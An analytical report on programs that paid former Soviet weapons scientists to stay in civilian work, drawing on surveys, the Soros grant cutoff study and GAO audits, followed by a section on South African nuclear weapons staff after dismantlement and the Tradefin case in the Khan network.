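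The evidence about the grants is the gap of 13 percentage points between the two groups. With about 300 people in each group, that is roughly four times the standard error, which measures how much such a gap would vary by chance from sample to sample. This calculation treats the respondents as a simple random sample. Scientists at the same institute probably think alike, so the true uncertainty is larger, but chance is still unlikely to explain the whole gap.

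Older scientists, women, and people living in or near Moscow were less willing to go. Scientists with a Western grant were also less willing than those with only Russian grants. This comparison is useful because both groups had won funding, so they probably differed less in ability and ambition than scientists with and without grants. In the lecture, Ball concluded that "the programs work".

### Why the grants may have done less than the survey suggests

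Interview answers about what people would consider are a poor guide to what they will do. If one-fifth of Russia's core weapons researchers had been ready to leave, they would have numbered at least 2,000 by the National Research Council's lowest estimate, but there are a few dozen known cases at most. Telling an interviewer that you would consider moving to Pyongyang is easier than moving there, which means leaving home and perhaps breaking the law. The answers could still reflect a real difference between grant holders and others if both groups exaggerated to the same degree.

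Respondents may not have answered the survey candidly. Grant holders had more reason than other scientists to hide any interest in moves they knew their donors disapproved of. The State Department's science-centers program, which was responsible for American support of the ISTC, paid for the survey to evaluate its own work. Respondents who knew or guessed this might have worried that a careless answer could lose them their next grant.

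The scientists who won grants probably also differed from the rest to begin with. Someone with good English, friends at a German university and a strong publication record was more likely to get Western money, and less likely to want a job in North Korea even without it. Researchers can adjust statistically for age, sex and place of residence, but adjusting for ambition or attachment to home is much harder.

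Scientists who had applied and been refused would be a fairer comparison, since they had also wanted a grant. But there were only about 70 of them, so an estimate for that group alone would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The 25 percent figure in the lecture summary covers both this group and the much larger group that had never applied.

The survey also missed the best-known weapons scientists. Russia's atomic energy ministry refused access to its institutes, including Arzamas-16 and Chelyabinsk-70. Ball and Gerber therefore surveyed scientists elsewhere whose fields could be relevant to weapons. The article's abstract calls them "WMD scientists", but the Wilson Center distinguishes respondents who had done weapons-related research from those who had not.

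Weapons experience made no difference to whether respondents would consider moving. This is mildly reassuring because it suggests that people with dangerous knowledge were no more eager to leave than their colleagues. It also supports directing grants to them, since keeping a weapons specialist from leaving is worth more if everyone is equally likely to leave. But it does not show that the grants worked equally well on both groups. Nuclear weapons designers in closed cities lived under quite different restrictions from biologists at open institutes, and the ministry's refusal left those designers out of the comparison.

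Valentin Tikhonov, a Russian sociologist, was able to reach such people. His surveys covered five nuclear cities, including the homes of both design laboratories, and three missile enterprises, one of them in Miass. RFE/RL (2001), the American-funded broadcaster, noted that Western scholars still could not enter some of these places. Tikhonov found the following:

| Answer | Experts in nuclear cities | Experts at missile enterprises |
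|---|---|---|
| Had to take a second job | 58% | 28% |
| Reported worse conditions than in 1992 | 89% | 67% |
| Wanted to work or live abroad | 14% | 25% |
| Would work in another country's military complex | – | 21% |

The nuclear experts were apparently worse off but less interested in leaving, which does not fit the assumption behind the grants that poverty drives scientists abroad. Secrecy rules, isolation and loyalty to the institute may have mattered more, though the two groups could also have differed in age or in how freely they answered. The willingness to do military work abroad is worrying, but "another country" includes the United States as well as Iran. "After all, I will be working, not robbing or killing," said one respondent, who saw no moral difficulty in taking foreign money.

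These surveys do not compare grant recipients with non-recipients, so they cannot show whether Ball and Gerber's result would hold in the nuclear cities. They do suggest that a group the ministry had closed to Western researchers was less mobile than the missile engineers, so there was less emigration for the grants to prevent.

### The Soros grants and the three-article rule

Ganguli had a better way to separate the effect of a grant from differences between the scientists who got one and those who didn't. In December 1992 the financier George Soros announced $100 million for scientists in the former Soviet Union. His International Science Foundation wanted to pay out $500 emergency grants within months, so it used a test that was quick to apply: whether a scientist had published at least three articles in approved journals since 1988. Applicants who passed received the money automatically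 if they had earned no more than $1,000 in 1992 and had not worked abroad for more than three months that year.

Simply comparing people with and without grants would still be misleading, because those who had published more in the past were likely to publish more in the future. Ganguli therefore compared scientists who barely qualified with those who barely missed.

Ganguli gives the example of two similar physicists in Moscow who each published two articles in 1992. One had also published an article in 1988, making three in the qualifying period, while the other's earlier article appeared in 1987, too early to count. The date of one old article should have little to do with either physicist's talent or wish to stay in science. If large groups of such scientists later behave differently, the grant is the most likely reason.

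The cutoff did not cleanly separate recipients from non-recipients in the data, because many eligible scientists never applied and some records were matched to the wrong person. About 26 percent of scientists just above the cutoff appear as grant recipients, compared with 11 percent just below it, so eligibility raised the chance of having a grant by only 15 percentage points. To find the effect of the grant itself, Ganguli divided the jump in later output at the cutoff by the jump in the share of scientists with grants. The eligible group published about 0.4 more articles per person in 1994–97, and dividing 0.4 by 0.15 gives between two and three extra articles for each scientist who received a grant because they were eligible.

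The main estimates also adjust for how long each scientist had been publishing:

| Outcome | Scientists just below the cutoff | Estimated effect of a grant |
|---|---|---|
| Articles, 1994–97 | 1.7 | +1.9 |
| Articles, 1998–2002 | 1.9 | +2.9 |
| Still publishing, 1994–97 | 60% | +8 points (could be chance) |
| Still publishing, 1998–2002 | 50% | +41 points |
| Emigrated after 1993, among those still publishing | 10% | −12 points (could be chance) |

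Ganguli's checks make it less likely that the method itself produced these results. Before 1993, the two groups published at similar rates. When Ganguli repeated the analysis with a cutoff of four articles, which had no effect on eligibility, there was no jump in later output. Ganguli also found no effect when testing an imaginary grant program set ten years earlier.

The exact sizes of these effects are less certain. Because eligibility changed so few people's chances of a grant, the method multiplies any difference at the cutoff, along with any error, by about seven. The estimated 12-point fall in emigration cannot be taken literally, because the emigration rate was only 10 percent. A simpler comparison, which included scientists whether or not they had received the money, found that those just above the cutoff published about 20 percent more per year than those just below, though the evidence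 for that figure is only moderately strong. The published article, *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli 2017), covers a program that made grants to over 28,000 scientists, and confirms that the grants more than doubled publications among scientists near the cutoff, kept more of them in science and had lasting effects.

A $500 grant could have a large effect because it was about a year's salary at the time. The effect was larger where people had fewer alternatives. Outside Moscow, a grant raised the share of scientists still publishing in 1994–97 by an estimated 38 percentage points, while in Moscow it had no clear effect. If weapons scientists responded the same way, ISTC grants probably kept more people at work in remote cities in the mid-1990s than after the Russian economy recovered.

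### Why publication records cannot reveal proliferation

Ganguli studied basic scientists, not weapons designers, many of whom could not have met the three-article rule. The results also apply only to scientists near the cutoff, who had published relatively little. A leading specialist with several sources of income might have responded differently to the same payment.

Ganguli's measures would be a problem even in a study of weapons scientists. Ganguli counted scientists as having left science if they stopped publishing, and as having emigrated if they published from a foreign address. A chemist who quit to open a shop and one who stopped publishing to work in a secret laboratory abroad would both be counted as having left science. Ganguli found that the $500 grants reduced emigration from Moscow, but the emigration visible in journals would mainly be to universities in places such as the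 United States, Europe and Israel. Those moves were never the main worry.

Another part of the same program may have encouraged scientists to emigrate. The foundation gave an extra $1,000 to the research teams of about 2,000 leading scientists. Ganguli matched these leaders with similar scientists whose teams had received nothing. The leaders with team grants published about 8 percent more but were 5.7 percentage points more likely to emigrate. Ganguli suspects that the money kept them productive long enough to find jobs abroad. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the three-article rule, because the leaders may have differed from their matches in ways the records did not capture.

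Keeping scientists in research does not clearly help nonproliferation either, since it also keeps some of their skills in practice. Whether that makes the world safer depends on who might later employ them, and neither Ganguli's data nor Ball and Gerber's survey covers that later employment.

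## Civilian jobs, and the charge that aid sustained weapons institutes

An ISTC grant typically ended after two or three years, and the scientist then needed another. In 1994 the US Department of Energy, which owns the American nuclear weapons laboratories, began the Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention (IPP) to end this dependence. The program was meant to supplement scientists' salaries at first and then help create permanent jobs for them in private companies.

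### How an IPP project worked

The fullest account of the program is *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal spending for Congress. An American national laboratory usually wrote the project proposal, although the idea could come from a former Soviet institute or an American company. Later, the department approved projects only after an American company had joined. The company matched the government's contribution in cash, equipment or employees' time, and worked with the laboratory to turn the research into something it could sell.

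An association of these companies checked that each proposal had at least the outline of a business plan. A board of the laboratories then reviewed the proposal, followed by the department's headquarters, which consulted the State and Defense Departments. The institute then did the research and sent its results to the American laboratory. The department paid the scientists through the ISTC, its sister center in Ukraine or an American foundation, because all three were exempt from foreign taxes.

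By October 2007 the department listed 929 projects, including drafts and inactive ones. Of these, 447 were early projects between laboratories, with no company involved, and 479 had a company sharing the cost. Only three were business ventures meant to support themselves, though companies also reported jobs from other projects.

Projects could stall because they relied on companies. One project, to build up banks of chemical compounds for industry, took eight years, including three or four when it sat idle after a larger firm bought the American partner and lost interest. Paying a scientist could involve seven different offices, and scientists at 9 of the 22 institutes that GAO interviewed had waited between three months and a year for their money. Such delays fit poorly with the program's original purpose of helping people who might sell secrets because they needed money.

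### The Nuclear Cities Initiative

In September 1998 the United States and Russia agreed on a second program, the Nuclear Cities Initiative, for Russia's ten closed nuclear cities. About 760,000 people lived there, and 122,000 of them worked in the main nuclear enterprises. Russia wanted to shrink its weapons complex and estimated that the cities would need 30,000 to 50,000 new jobs over the next several years. The program started in Sarov, Snezhinsk (the home of Chelyabinsk-70) and Zheleznogorsk.

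GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2001) reports that after about two years the program's 26 projects employed some 370 people, mostly part time. That was about 1 percent of the lowest estimate of the jobs needed. Around 40 percent of the work came from a new computing center in Sarov, where employees of the weapons institute did contract research for Los Alamos while keeping their jobs and salaries at the institute.

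About half the projects were not designed to employ weapons scientists. They paid for things like school exchanges, medical equipment and a small-business loan program, whose borrowers mostly ran shops. The department argued that better living conditions would attract investors, but none of the industry officials who spoke to GAO said better conditions would make them more likely to invest.

Eight projects were supposed to become lasting businesses, but only one had created jobs by early 2001. In that project, which had a budget of $395,000, six employees left the weapons institute in Snezhinsk and founded a company that sold and serviced bar-code equipment. The project did redirect the six from their weapons jobs, but it cost up to $66,000 per person. The department had greater hopes for Avangard, a weapons assembly plant in Sarov, where a Western company planned to make kidney dialysis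 supplies and hire about 150 of the plant's workers full time.

### Why few companies came

Russia sometimes refused Americans entry to the closed cities. The Energy Department listed 25 refusals between 1999 and early 2001, including some to members of Congress. Several industry representatives told GAO that even the 45-day wait for a permit would cause serious problems for a business there. The cities were also far from customers, and people who had always depended on government orders had little experience in selling.

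Russian officials did not always want what the Americans proposed. In Zheleznogorsk the department spent about $114,000 on a plan to produce canola oil before canceling it. The mayor preferred barley, which could be made into beer and vodka and bring in taxes. Another project there, to recycle lamps containing mercury, ended because the Russian atomic energy ministry would not let the technology out of the restricted part of the city.

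The department had also approved the first projects without properly checking whether they could make money, because it wanted to start quickly. IPP already required a company as a partner, but the cities initiative did not until January 2001. GAO thought most of the initiative's early commercial projects would have failed IPP's review.

The most successful business that GAO found in the cities had no help from the US government. A large American computer company had begun hiring former weapons scientists in Sarov about seven years earlier and by then employed around 100. Programming may suit a closed city better than manufacturing does, because software can be delivered electronically and customers rarely need to visit. The example also suggests that a company with a use for the scientists could tolerate the permits. South Africa had no such closed cities, but its attempt to convert a weapons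 plant to commercial work also failed.

### The 2007 audit

By April 2007 the department reported that IPP had supported over 16,770 scientists, engineers and technicians and created 2,790 long-term private jobs. GAO's auditors chose 207 projects for close review, aiming to cover a range of places, laboratories and costs. They could obtain or reconstruct complete payment records for 97 of these projects, covering 6,453 people. Because the auditors picked the projects by judgment and not at random, percentages from this sample cannot be applied to the whole program.

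To be paid, each participant had to declare any weapons experience on a form. The auditors counted those declarations. (The averages in the last column are payments divided by people.)

| Participants in the 97 projects | People | Share | Payments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed weapons experience | 2,981 | 46% | $15.0 million | $5,000 |
| Claimed none | 3,472 | 54% | $10.1 million | $2,900 |
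| Born in 1970 or later (also counted above) | 972 | 15% | $3.6 million | $3,700 |

The department's rules required at least 60 percent of the people on a project to have Soviet-era weapons experience, and 58 of the 97 projects fell short. The money was somewhat better targeted than the staffing, because people who claimed weapons experience received about 60 percent of it.

These figures depend on what people chose to report. Two of the three payment organizations had no code for "no weapons experience", so a weapons designer who left the line blank would look the same as a chemist who had never worked on weapons. Some laboratory officials told the auditors that Russian law forbade asking participants about their backgrounds. The true share of weapons scientists may therefore be higher than 46 percent, or lower if institutes exaggerated their staff's experience.

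The department could not settle the matter because it seldom checked participants' backgrounds. It described a review of up to ten stages, but officials at several stages told GAO that they could not verify anyone's background or that somebody else was responsible. The department had reviewed 18 people for a project on straw-fired boilers in Ukraine, but the project paid 24, only five of whom were on the original list. In another case, a laboratory official was confident that a $250,000 project supported former biological weapons scientists. When GAO's auditors visited in July 2007, the Russian project leader told them that neither he nor his institute had ever done biological weapons work, and the department canceled the project that month.

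The job figures were weaker still. They came from an unaudited annual survey of companies and institutes. One company official estimated jobs by dividing what the firm spent at Russian and Ukrainian institutes by the average pay of engineers in its Moscow office. At an institute credited with 350 jobs, officials could account for no more than 160, most of them part time. The department also counted 510 jobs from a project on thorium reactor fuel, but a separate department contract had paid for over 400 of them, and by 2007 at most 12 people were still doing related work. Of the 2,790 jobs, 898 were part time, and the people in them could still be working at a weapons institute.

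Officials at 10 of the 22 institutes said the money helped them recruit and keep younger scientists. GAO objected that the program was meant for people who had worked on Soviet weapons. Livermore officials countered that young staff also belonged in the projects because weapons expertise passes from one generation to the next. If so, that is also a reason not to help a weapons institute hire young scientists, who would preserve its tacit knowledge.

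### The department's reply

The department said payment data from all its projects showed that most participants had weapons experience. GAO could not check this and doubted that anyone had gone through all the records in the time available for comment. The department also said it had since confirmed the 350 jobs, but it gave GAO no documents. It complained, with some justification, that the auditors had turned down the institute's offer of further paperwork. GAO replied that the institute's officials had said the figure did not come from them.

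The department replied that its rules allowed both young scientists and part-time jobs. That fairly answers a charge of breaking the rules, but the department had presented the job total to Congress as a measure of success without separating full-time from part-time work.

The department rejected the call to reassess the program, but reviewed it anyway after a congressional hearing. GAO later reported that the department's intelligence office had begun checking the names of foreign participants in all projects. The department also decided to phase out more than 50 projects at lower-priority institutes by 2010.

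### Keeping a team and its capability together

Even a perfectly targeted program would have faced the more serious charge that aid which keeps a weapons team together also preserves its ability to make weapons. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1999) found that some scientists in IPP were still working on Russian weapons. Jesse Helms, chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, called it "absolutely unacceptable" to pay people who spent their time on "poison gas, biological agents and new nuclear weapons designs" (Acronym Institute, 1999).

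Congress then barred IPP from paying anyone still working on chemical or biological weapons, or on missiles to deliver them. The ban did not cover people still working on nuclear weapons, although most IPP projects involved nuclear specialists.

The ISTC and its Ukrainian sister center faced the same charge. GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001) has the best figures on it. In 2000, 6,544 senior weapons scientists worked on projects the State Department funded through the two centers. Nearly half (3,156) worked 50 days or fewer, and three quarters worked 100 days or fewer. Only 207 worked 200 days or more, which is close to full time.

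The scientists remained free to work on weapons for the rest of the year, and auditors had to give 20 to 35 days' notice of a visit. The State Department replied that monitoring scientists outside their project hours would be impractical. This was reasonable, but without such monitoring the department could not tell whether a grant replaced weapons work or just supplemented a weapons salary.

The group that reviewed each proposal for the U.S. State Department also considered whether the money might sustain a weapons institute that would otherwise have cut back its research. It turned down a proposal for a rocket to launch several satellites at once because the same technology could launch several warheads.

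The aid mattered more to some institutes than to others. The weapons laboratory in Sarov employed about 24,000 people in 2007, and its main task was keeping Russia's nuclear weapons safe and reliable. Moscow would have paid for that work without American help, so a few hundred part-time projects can have made little difference to the laboratory's survival. At a large physics institute in Kharkiv, IPP provided no more than 2 percent of the budget. But a smaller center in Kyiv, which had split off from a welding institute to work with foreign partners, received more than half its funding from IPP. American money clearly helped keep that team together, though Ukraine had no nuclear weapons program for it to return to.

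The charge is strongest for biological weapons, which Russia had promised not to have. GAO's *Biological Weapons* (2000) reported that the United States was expanding a previously modest program for former Soviet bioweapons scientists. Four institutes under the Russian Defense Ministry had never submitted a project to the ISTC, so American officials had no access to their scientists and remained unsure what Russia intended to do with its inherited capability. If a secret program survived, grants to nearby civilian institutes could have preserved skills it could use.

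### The institutes linked to Bushehr

In February 2008 members of Congress raised the related problem that some of the Russian institutes in IPP were also supplying technology and expertise for the nuclear power plant Russia was building at Bushehr in Iran. Arnaudo's *GAO Report Chides Energy Department Program* describes a House hearing at which John Dingell, the committee's chairman, asked whether American money could end up funding work on the plant.

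Samuel Bodman, the energy secretary, said the projects were not helping Iran's nuclear program and that scientists received money only when they delivered a product. Dingell asked whether the payments also covered the institutes' overhead, and Bodman did not know. Ed Markey, another member, asked whether the program broke a 2005 law against direct or indirect nuclear assistance to countries that sponsor terrorism. Bodman could not answer that either and ordered a review.

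Bodman's answer addressed diversion of the money, but an institute that receives American funds for one project can spend more of its own on another. Russia was also building the Bushehr plant openly under a state contract, and salary supplements could do little to prevent official sales of that kind. The department later reviewed all IPP payments, found at least one institute of possible concern, and canceled two projects there. GAO did not name the institute or connect it to Bushehr.

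### The case for an intact institute

Supporters of the programs thought breaking up the institutes would have been more dangerous. The Arms Control Association's *Maintaining the Proliferation Fight In the Former Soviet Union* backed the Nuclear Cities Initiative as a way to shrink Russia's weapons complex "without throwing scientists out on the street". Colleagues at a known institute would notice if a designer went missing. If the institute closes, that designer may be much harder to find.

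The White House budget office accepted part of this argument in a 2004 assessment of the State Department's program, *Nonproliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction Expertise*. The office credited the program with helping to keep an "enormous community" of weapons scientists in the former Soviet Union, and listed opening closed institutes to Western researchers among the program's goals. But it found that the program had met its long-term goals only to a small extent and needed to do more to show that participants stayed in peaceful work. The office relied on Ball and Gerber's survey for evidence that the danger persisted.

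Kharkiv offers only limited support for the fear of dispersal. The physics institute there shrank from about 6,500 employees before 1991 to 2,500 in 2007, and this loss of staff caused no known harm. Many young specialists left for countries such as Germany, Israel and Canada. The institute's officials knew of nobody who had gone to a country of concern, though they might not have known, and they had reason to protect the institute's name.

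The defense also depends on Americans being able to see inside the institutes, and often they could do so only partly. Officials in Snezhinsk refused to let an American laboratory expert see some fiber-optic equipment for the Nuclear Cities Initiative, though the expert had seen it two years earlier on a visit under IPP. Americans did get into other institutes, such as the plant disease institute that Lugar and Obama visited, and they could not have kept track of the staff as easily if it had scattered.

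Supporters of the aid have the stronger argument about Russia's nuclear laboratories, because the aid added little capability and gave Americans some contact with the people there. At the closed biological institutes, the United States had no such contact and no assurance that weapons work had ended.

### Agencies' interests and the end of the programs

Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, offers another explanation for the disappointing results. She concluded from archives and interviews that the American programs had worked with many former weapons experts but found new careers for few, because the departments in charge put their own organizational interests first. Over time, each program focused more on how many people it had engaged and less on whether they had changed jobs or had weapons skills in the first place.

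The spending figures support this view. Of the $15.9 million spent on the Nuclear Cities Initiative by December 2000, about 70 percent was spent in the United States, nearly all of it at the national laboratories. Overhead and labor accounted for three quarters of the laboratories' spending in the United States. The Energy Department called these start-up costs, but a senior official at the Russian atomic energy ministry said he had expected about 65 percent of the money to reach Russia. Congress then required that at least 51 percent of the initiative's funding for 2001 be spent in Russia.

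In 2007 IPP was also still funding 35 projects at 17 institutes that the State Department had "graduated" from its own program because it judged them able to support themselves. A senior Energy Department official told GAO that the department had extended IPP to Iraq, Libya and a new nuclear energy initiative to keep the program relevant.

Self-interest explains the flattering statistics better than it explains the shortage of jobs. American laboratories were not responsible for Sarov's remoteness or the 45-day rule. Russian funding also fell short. By Weiner's account, in 1998 Russia pledged $1 billion to convert and restructure its nuclear weapons complex but delivered less than $200 million.

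The Nuclear Cities Initiative ended in September 2006, after its agreement with Russia expired and the two governments did not renew it. IPP continued under a new name, the Global Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention. Its budget request for 2010 dropped the targets for scientists engaged and for private jobs, leaving one performance measure, the share of funding from sources other than the US government. In September 2011 the department told GAO that commercial success was now only a secondary benefit and that it was still considering what the program should do next.

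## South Africa's weapons staff after dismantlement

After South Africa destroyed its nuclear weapons, most of the weapons staff it laid off got standard severance pay and no retraining. In Russia, which kept its weapons, foreign governments paid grants to the scientists who had built them. About 400 people worked directly on nuclear explosives in South Africa at some time between 1970 and 1993, according to the University of Pretoria's *Proliferation Risk Assessment of Former Nuclear Explosives/Weapons Program Personnel* (2007). André Buys, who wrote the paper, had managed the weapons plant for much of the 1980s.

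Barletta and Ellington (1999), in *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, give higher counts of about 1,000 participants in all and 400 at the peak. Buys left out people who helped indirectly, such as those who enriched the uranium, which probably explains much of the difference. His definition also excluded a man involved in the best-known South African case of nuclear trafficking.

### The staff who took the weapons apart

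The program began in 1971, when the state's Atomic Energy Board started secret research on nuclear explosives for mining. Armscor, the state arms company, took over around 1980 and built the weapons at Kentron Circle, a plant west of Pretoria. It later added buildings nearby, and the complex became known as Advena.

In September 1989 the new president, F. W. de Klerk, told his advisers that South Africa could end its isolation only by giving up both apartheid and the weapons. The cabinet approved dismantlement in November, and the work began the following July. De Klerk chose to dismantle one complete weapon at a time, which preserved a deterrent until the last one was gone. The quickest method would have been to destroy half of every weapon first and then the other half. Barletta and Ellington report that Wynand Mouton, the physicist who audited the process, also thought the slower pace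 would help the team get used to the decision.

Most of the staff stayed on to dismantle the weapons. They removed the enriched uranium, melted it down and returned the last of it to the Atomic Energy Corporation, the board's successor, in September 1991. Keeping the staff was practical because they knew the weapons and already had security clearances, and it delayed the layoffs. It also kept together a team that could have rebuilt the weapons. According to *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme* (Kelley, 2020), the weapons stayed in storage for a time without their uranium so that the program could restart if necessary.

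Kelley, an American weapons engineer, visited the sites for the IAEA in 1993. He thought the staff handled the uranium well but disposed of everything else haphazardly. They cut up the gun barrels, left other parts in storage and paid little or no attention to computer codes. Mouton audited only the uranium.

### Advena's failed conversion

The weapons staff made up about 1 percent of Armscor's workforce, which shrank from 26,248 in 1989 to 15,210 as the government cut defense spending. Anyone leaving the nuclear program was therefore looking for work alongside thousands of other arms workers. Until de Klerk revealed the program in March 1993, its former staff could not tell employers what work they had done, and some complained to Buys of "gaps" in their CVs.

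The government hoped to keep the skills of Advena's staff in use by turning the plant into a business. In April 1992 Denel, a new state-owned company, took over most of Armscor's factories, including Advena. The plant offered precision machining and strong samarium-cobalt magnets. Some of these products could have had military uses abroad. In 1993 the analyst David Albright's *A curious conversion* examined whether they might help another country's weapons program and recommended ways to monitor them.

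Buys had thought the conversion promising, but Denel closed the plant in 1993. According to a 1994 account from the Institute for Science and International Security, commercial work there was still under way, though on a smaller scale than its planners had hoped, so some of it may have continued after the closure. Some former employees believed managers had abandoned the commercial projects too early. The first large layoffs came in 1991 and the last in 1993.

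### What former staff told Buys

In March 2004 Buys sent a questionnaire to the former staff he could trace. Of the 295 people on his list, 258 received it and 125 replied. Seven of those had joined too late to have worked on explosives, which left 118 usable replies, from somewhat less than a third of the estimated 400.

The respondents had chosen to reply, so they were not a random sample. To allow for this, Buys cut the sample to an effective size of 59, half its true size, and used the standard formula for the margin of error. For a result of 50 percent, where the margin is widest, the sum is:

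2 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 59) = 0.13, or 13 percentage points

If a result is 50 percent, the true figure for all former staff could thus be anywhere from 37 to 63 percent. The uncertainty is greater for smaller groups, and the same method gives a margin of up to 21 points for the 45 laid-off staff whose satisfaction Buys measured.

Halving the sample widens the margin of error but does not correct bias. No formula would show whether people with something to hide were less likely to reply. Buys did find that the difference between the share of men among the respondents (87 percent) and on the list (81 percent) could be due to chance. But that is little evidence that the respondents were typical in other ways, and only one person on the list had an overseas address.

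The forms also went back to the respondents' former plant manager, who could match each numbered form to a name. This may have encouraged people to reply, but anyone who had worked for a foreign weapons program would have had to admit it to him.

About 38 percent of respondents had lost their jobs in the layoffs, 31 percent had transferred to other state posts and 27 percent had resigned. Their next steps differed sharply:

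| How they left | Joined a firm or started one | Unemployed or retired | Moved to another state post | Scored "very dissatisfied" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resigned | 90% | 10% | 0% | 19% |
| Laid off* | 33% | 63% | 4% | 71% |
| Transferred | 3% | 0% | 97% | 22% |

*The first three figures in this row include a few people who retired.

The study's summary misstates the last column for two groups. Six people who resigned and eight who transferred were very dissatisfied, but the summary reports these numbers as 6 percent and 8 percent.

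"Very dissatisfied" is also a stronger label than the answers justify, because Buys never asked people how satisfied they were. He calculated a score by multiplying values for seven answers, including those on income, time out of work and the fairness of the severance package. Someone who took a pay cut and felt a sense of loss could count as very dissatisfied even if they thought the package was fair and bore no grudge. The scores are better evidence of hardship than of anger, since only 8.5 percent of respondents said they had left with a grudge.

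Income fell for 44 percent of respondents, and what they did next made a large difference:

| Next step | Income rose | Unchanged | Income fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joined another firm | 43% | 35% | 23% |
| Transferred within the state group | 16% | 58% | 26% |
| Unemployed, retired or started a business | 8% | 8% | 84% |
| All respondents | 22% | 34% | 44% |

A quarter of respondents found work directly related to their old jobs, and another 37.5 percent found somewhat related work. Buys expected these people to keep more of their income but found no clear link. Even among those with directly related jobs, 39 percent earned less than before.

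The state did little to help people change careers. Only 15.6 percent of the laid-off staff received retraining, and Advena paid for more than half of it. Some trained with an estate agency or a computer company. Transfers did more to keep people employed. Nearly a third of respondents moved to other jobs at the atomic energy agency or in the arms group, so the state retained a good part of its expertise without a program for that purpose.

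Two thirds remembered a briefing on keeping the work secret, but they disagreed about the rules. About 55 percent thought they could disclose nothing, while about 20 percent thought only technical details were secret. One person said, "I talk freely but nobody is very interested."

Respondents could choose more than one statement about the end of the program. About 66 percent felt a sense of loss and had found it hard to return to ordinary work, but 51 percent were glad the government had ended the program. Fourteen percent thought South Africa should have kept its weapons.

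Four of the 118 respondents had received nuclear or arms-related job offers from abroad. One had been approached while overseas and had not reported it at the time. Another respondent knew of someone who "had a contact in Syria". Buys did not investigate what the foreign offers involved. About 11 percent of respondents had worked overseas, but he warned that the true share could be higher because people still abroad were hard to reach.

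### Severance pay and the threat of March 1994

Armscor's standard severance package was one week's pay for each completed year of service. By the last layoffs, Denel was paying two weeks' salary for each year, up to six months' salary. The average employee had served seven and a half years, which meant about 7 weeks' pay under Armscor and 14 under Denel.

Among those who became unemployed, the median time out of work was six months. Armscor's payment covered about a quarter of that time and Denel's just over half. Most had found work within a year, but 13 percent were still unemployed after four years. A third of laid-off staff avoided unemployment by going straight to another firm or starting a business. Even so, nearly half of those laid off considered their packages unfair.

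They also expected better treatment than other arms workers. Many believed that the government had given Advena money to improve their packages, although according to Buys the money was for dismantlement and conversion. Some took Denel to court for unfair labor practices.

In March 1994, 16 former employees announced that they would sell information about the program to the highest bidder unless they received packages worth more than $1 million, or about $63,000 each if that was the total. Armscor obtained a court order forbidding them to reveal anything sensitive and threatened to prosecute them under the secrecy laws. The former employees dropped their threat to sell.

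The US Defense Intelligence Agency's *South Africa* (1994), a telegram of April 15, cited South African press reports that the 16 had also threatened to name the program's foreign equipment suppliers and had repeatedly offered to build bombs for anyone who would guarantee their salaries. The telegram named the Atomic Energy Corporation as their employer, but Buys, who knew the plant, linked them to Advena.

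Some of the 16 later told Buys privately that the threat had been a bluff to improve their bargaining position. They had a motive to say so, since the alternative was admitting that they had planned a serious crime, but the explanation fits what they did. People who intended to sell secrets would have gained nothing by announcing it in the press, which was bound to alert the police. Even a bluff was dangerous, because a foreign buyer might have believed it and approached one of them privately.

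### Why Buys expected trouble and found none

Before the survey, Buys built a model of how weapons knowledge might reach another country. A buyer would have to find a former employee who knew something useful and was willing to share it or could be forced to. The model broke this down into factors such as technical knowledge, loss of income, grudges and understanding of the secrecy rules. After the survey, Buys rated each factor as low, medium or high risk. The two serious problems were hardship after the layoffs and confusion about secrecy. He concluded that the overall risk had been moderate to high, though most former staff had posed no risk.

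Yet Buys knew of no former weapons employee who had contributed to proliferation, which surprised him. The model may give hardship too much weight. Buys found that layoffs led to unemployment and lower income, but he did not test whether poorer or angrier people were more likely to sell secrets, and could not have done so without any known sellers. Tikhonov's surveys in Russia also cast doubt on the idea that hardship drives experts abroad.

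One of Buys's explanations for the good outcome was that South African law made it a crime to help anyone develop nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. But that law dates from 1993, two years after the first large layoffs, so until then only the older secrecy laws applied. The law may have deterred some people, and the secrecy laws gave Armscor a quick way to respond to the 16.

He also pointed out that the staff had passed strict security checks and were used to keeping secrets. But the 16 had passed the same checks, and vetting evidently did not guarantee silence. In the late 1970s a former employee of the Atomic Energy Board had defected to the United States and told American intelligence about the explosives program, though the United States already had nuclear weapons.

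He also gave a political explanation. The staff generally shared Western views, and half of them agreed with ending the program, so few would have wanted to help a hostile state for political reasons. This is plausible, but it does not address people who would sell for money, as the 16 had threatened to do.

Buys also argued that few people knew enough to be dangerous, because only 26 percent said they had specialized knowledge or skills. But the question was about skills that the end of the program had made obsolete, so a machinist whose skills were still useful in a car factory could truthfully answer no and still be valuable to a foreign weapons program.

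The most convincing explanation is that few foreign buyers made offers, so staff who were struggling or resentful had little opportunity to sell their skills. This explanation depends on people having answered the survey honestly and on the survey having reached those most likely to have received an offer. If the 3.4 percent rate reported in the survey held for all 400 former staff, about 14 people would have received offers, and any one of them could have done serious harm.

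### Johan Meyer and the Khan network

A. Q. Khan's network found help in South Africa from people who had played peripheral roles in the old program. The Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network* traces the deal to a dinner in Dubai in late 1999. One of Khan's associates asked Gerhard Wisser, the German head of a South African engineering company, to find a manufacturer for a system of pipes. Wisser's company had imported equipment for the apartheid government's nuclear program. He recommended Johan Meyer, whom he knew from that time.

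Meyer had left the state's uranium enrichment company in 1980 and started a business that supplied it with piping. He now owned Tradefin, an engineering firm outside Johannesburg. Over about three years Tradefin built a two-story steel system to feed uranium gas into 1,000 centrifuges and collect the enriched product. The network supplied drawings from Pakistan, but they were so poor that Wisser lent Meyer one of his engineers, Daniel Geiges, to improve them.

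The network sent Tradefin a special lathe to make the centrifuges' rotors, but the right steel was not available in South Africa. Meyer returned the lathe in December 2001, and American officials later found it in Libya. The network had the centrifuges made in Malaysia instead.

In September 2004 police raided Tradefin and found the system packed in 11 shipping containers, ready to go to Libya. A South African official put its weight at 200 tons and its value at about $33 million. Meyer admitted knowing it was for a nuclear plant, though his lawyer said he had not known which country would get it. Prosecutors dropped the charges in return for his evidence.

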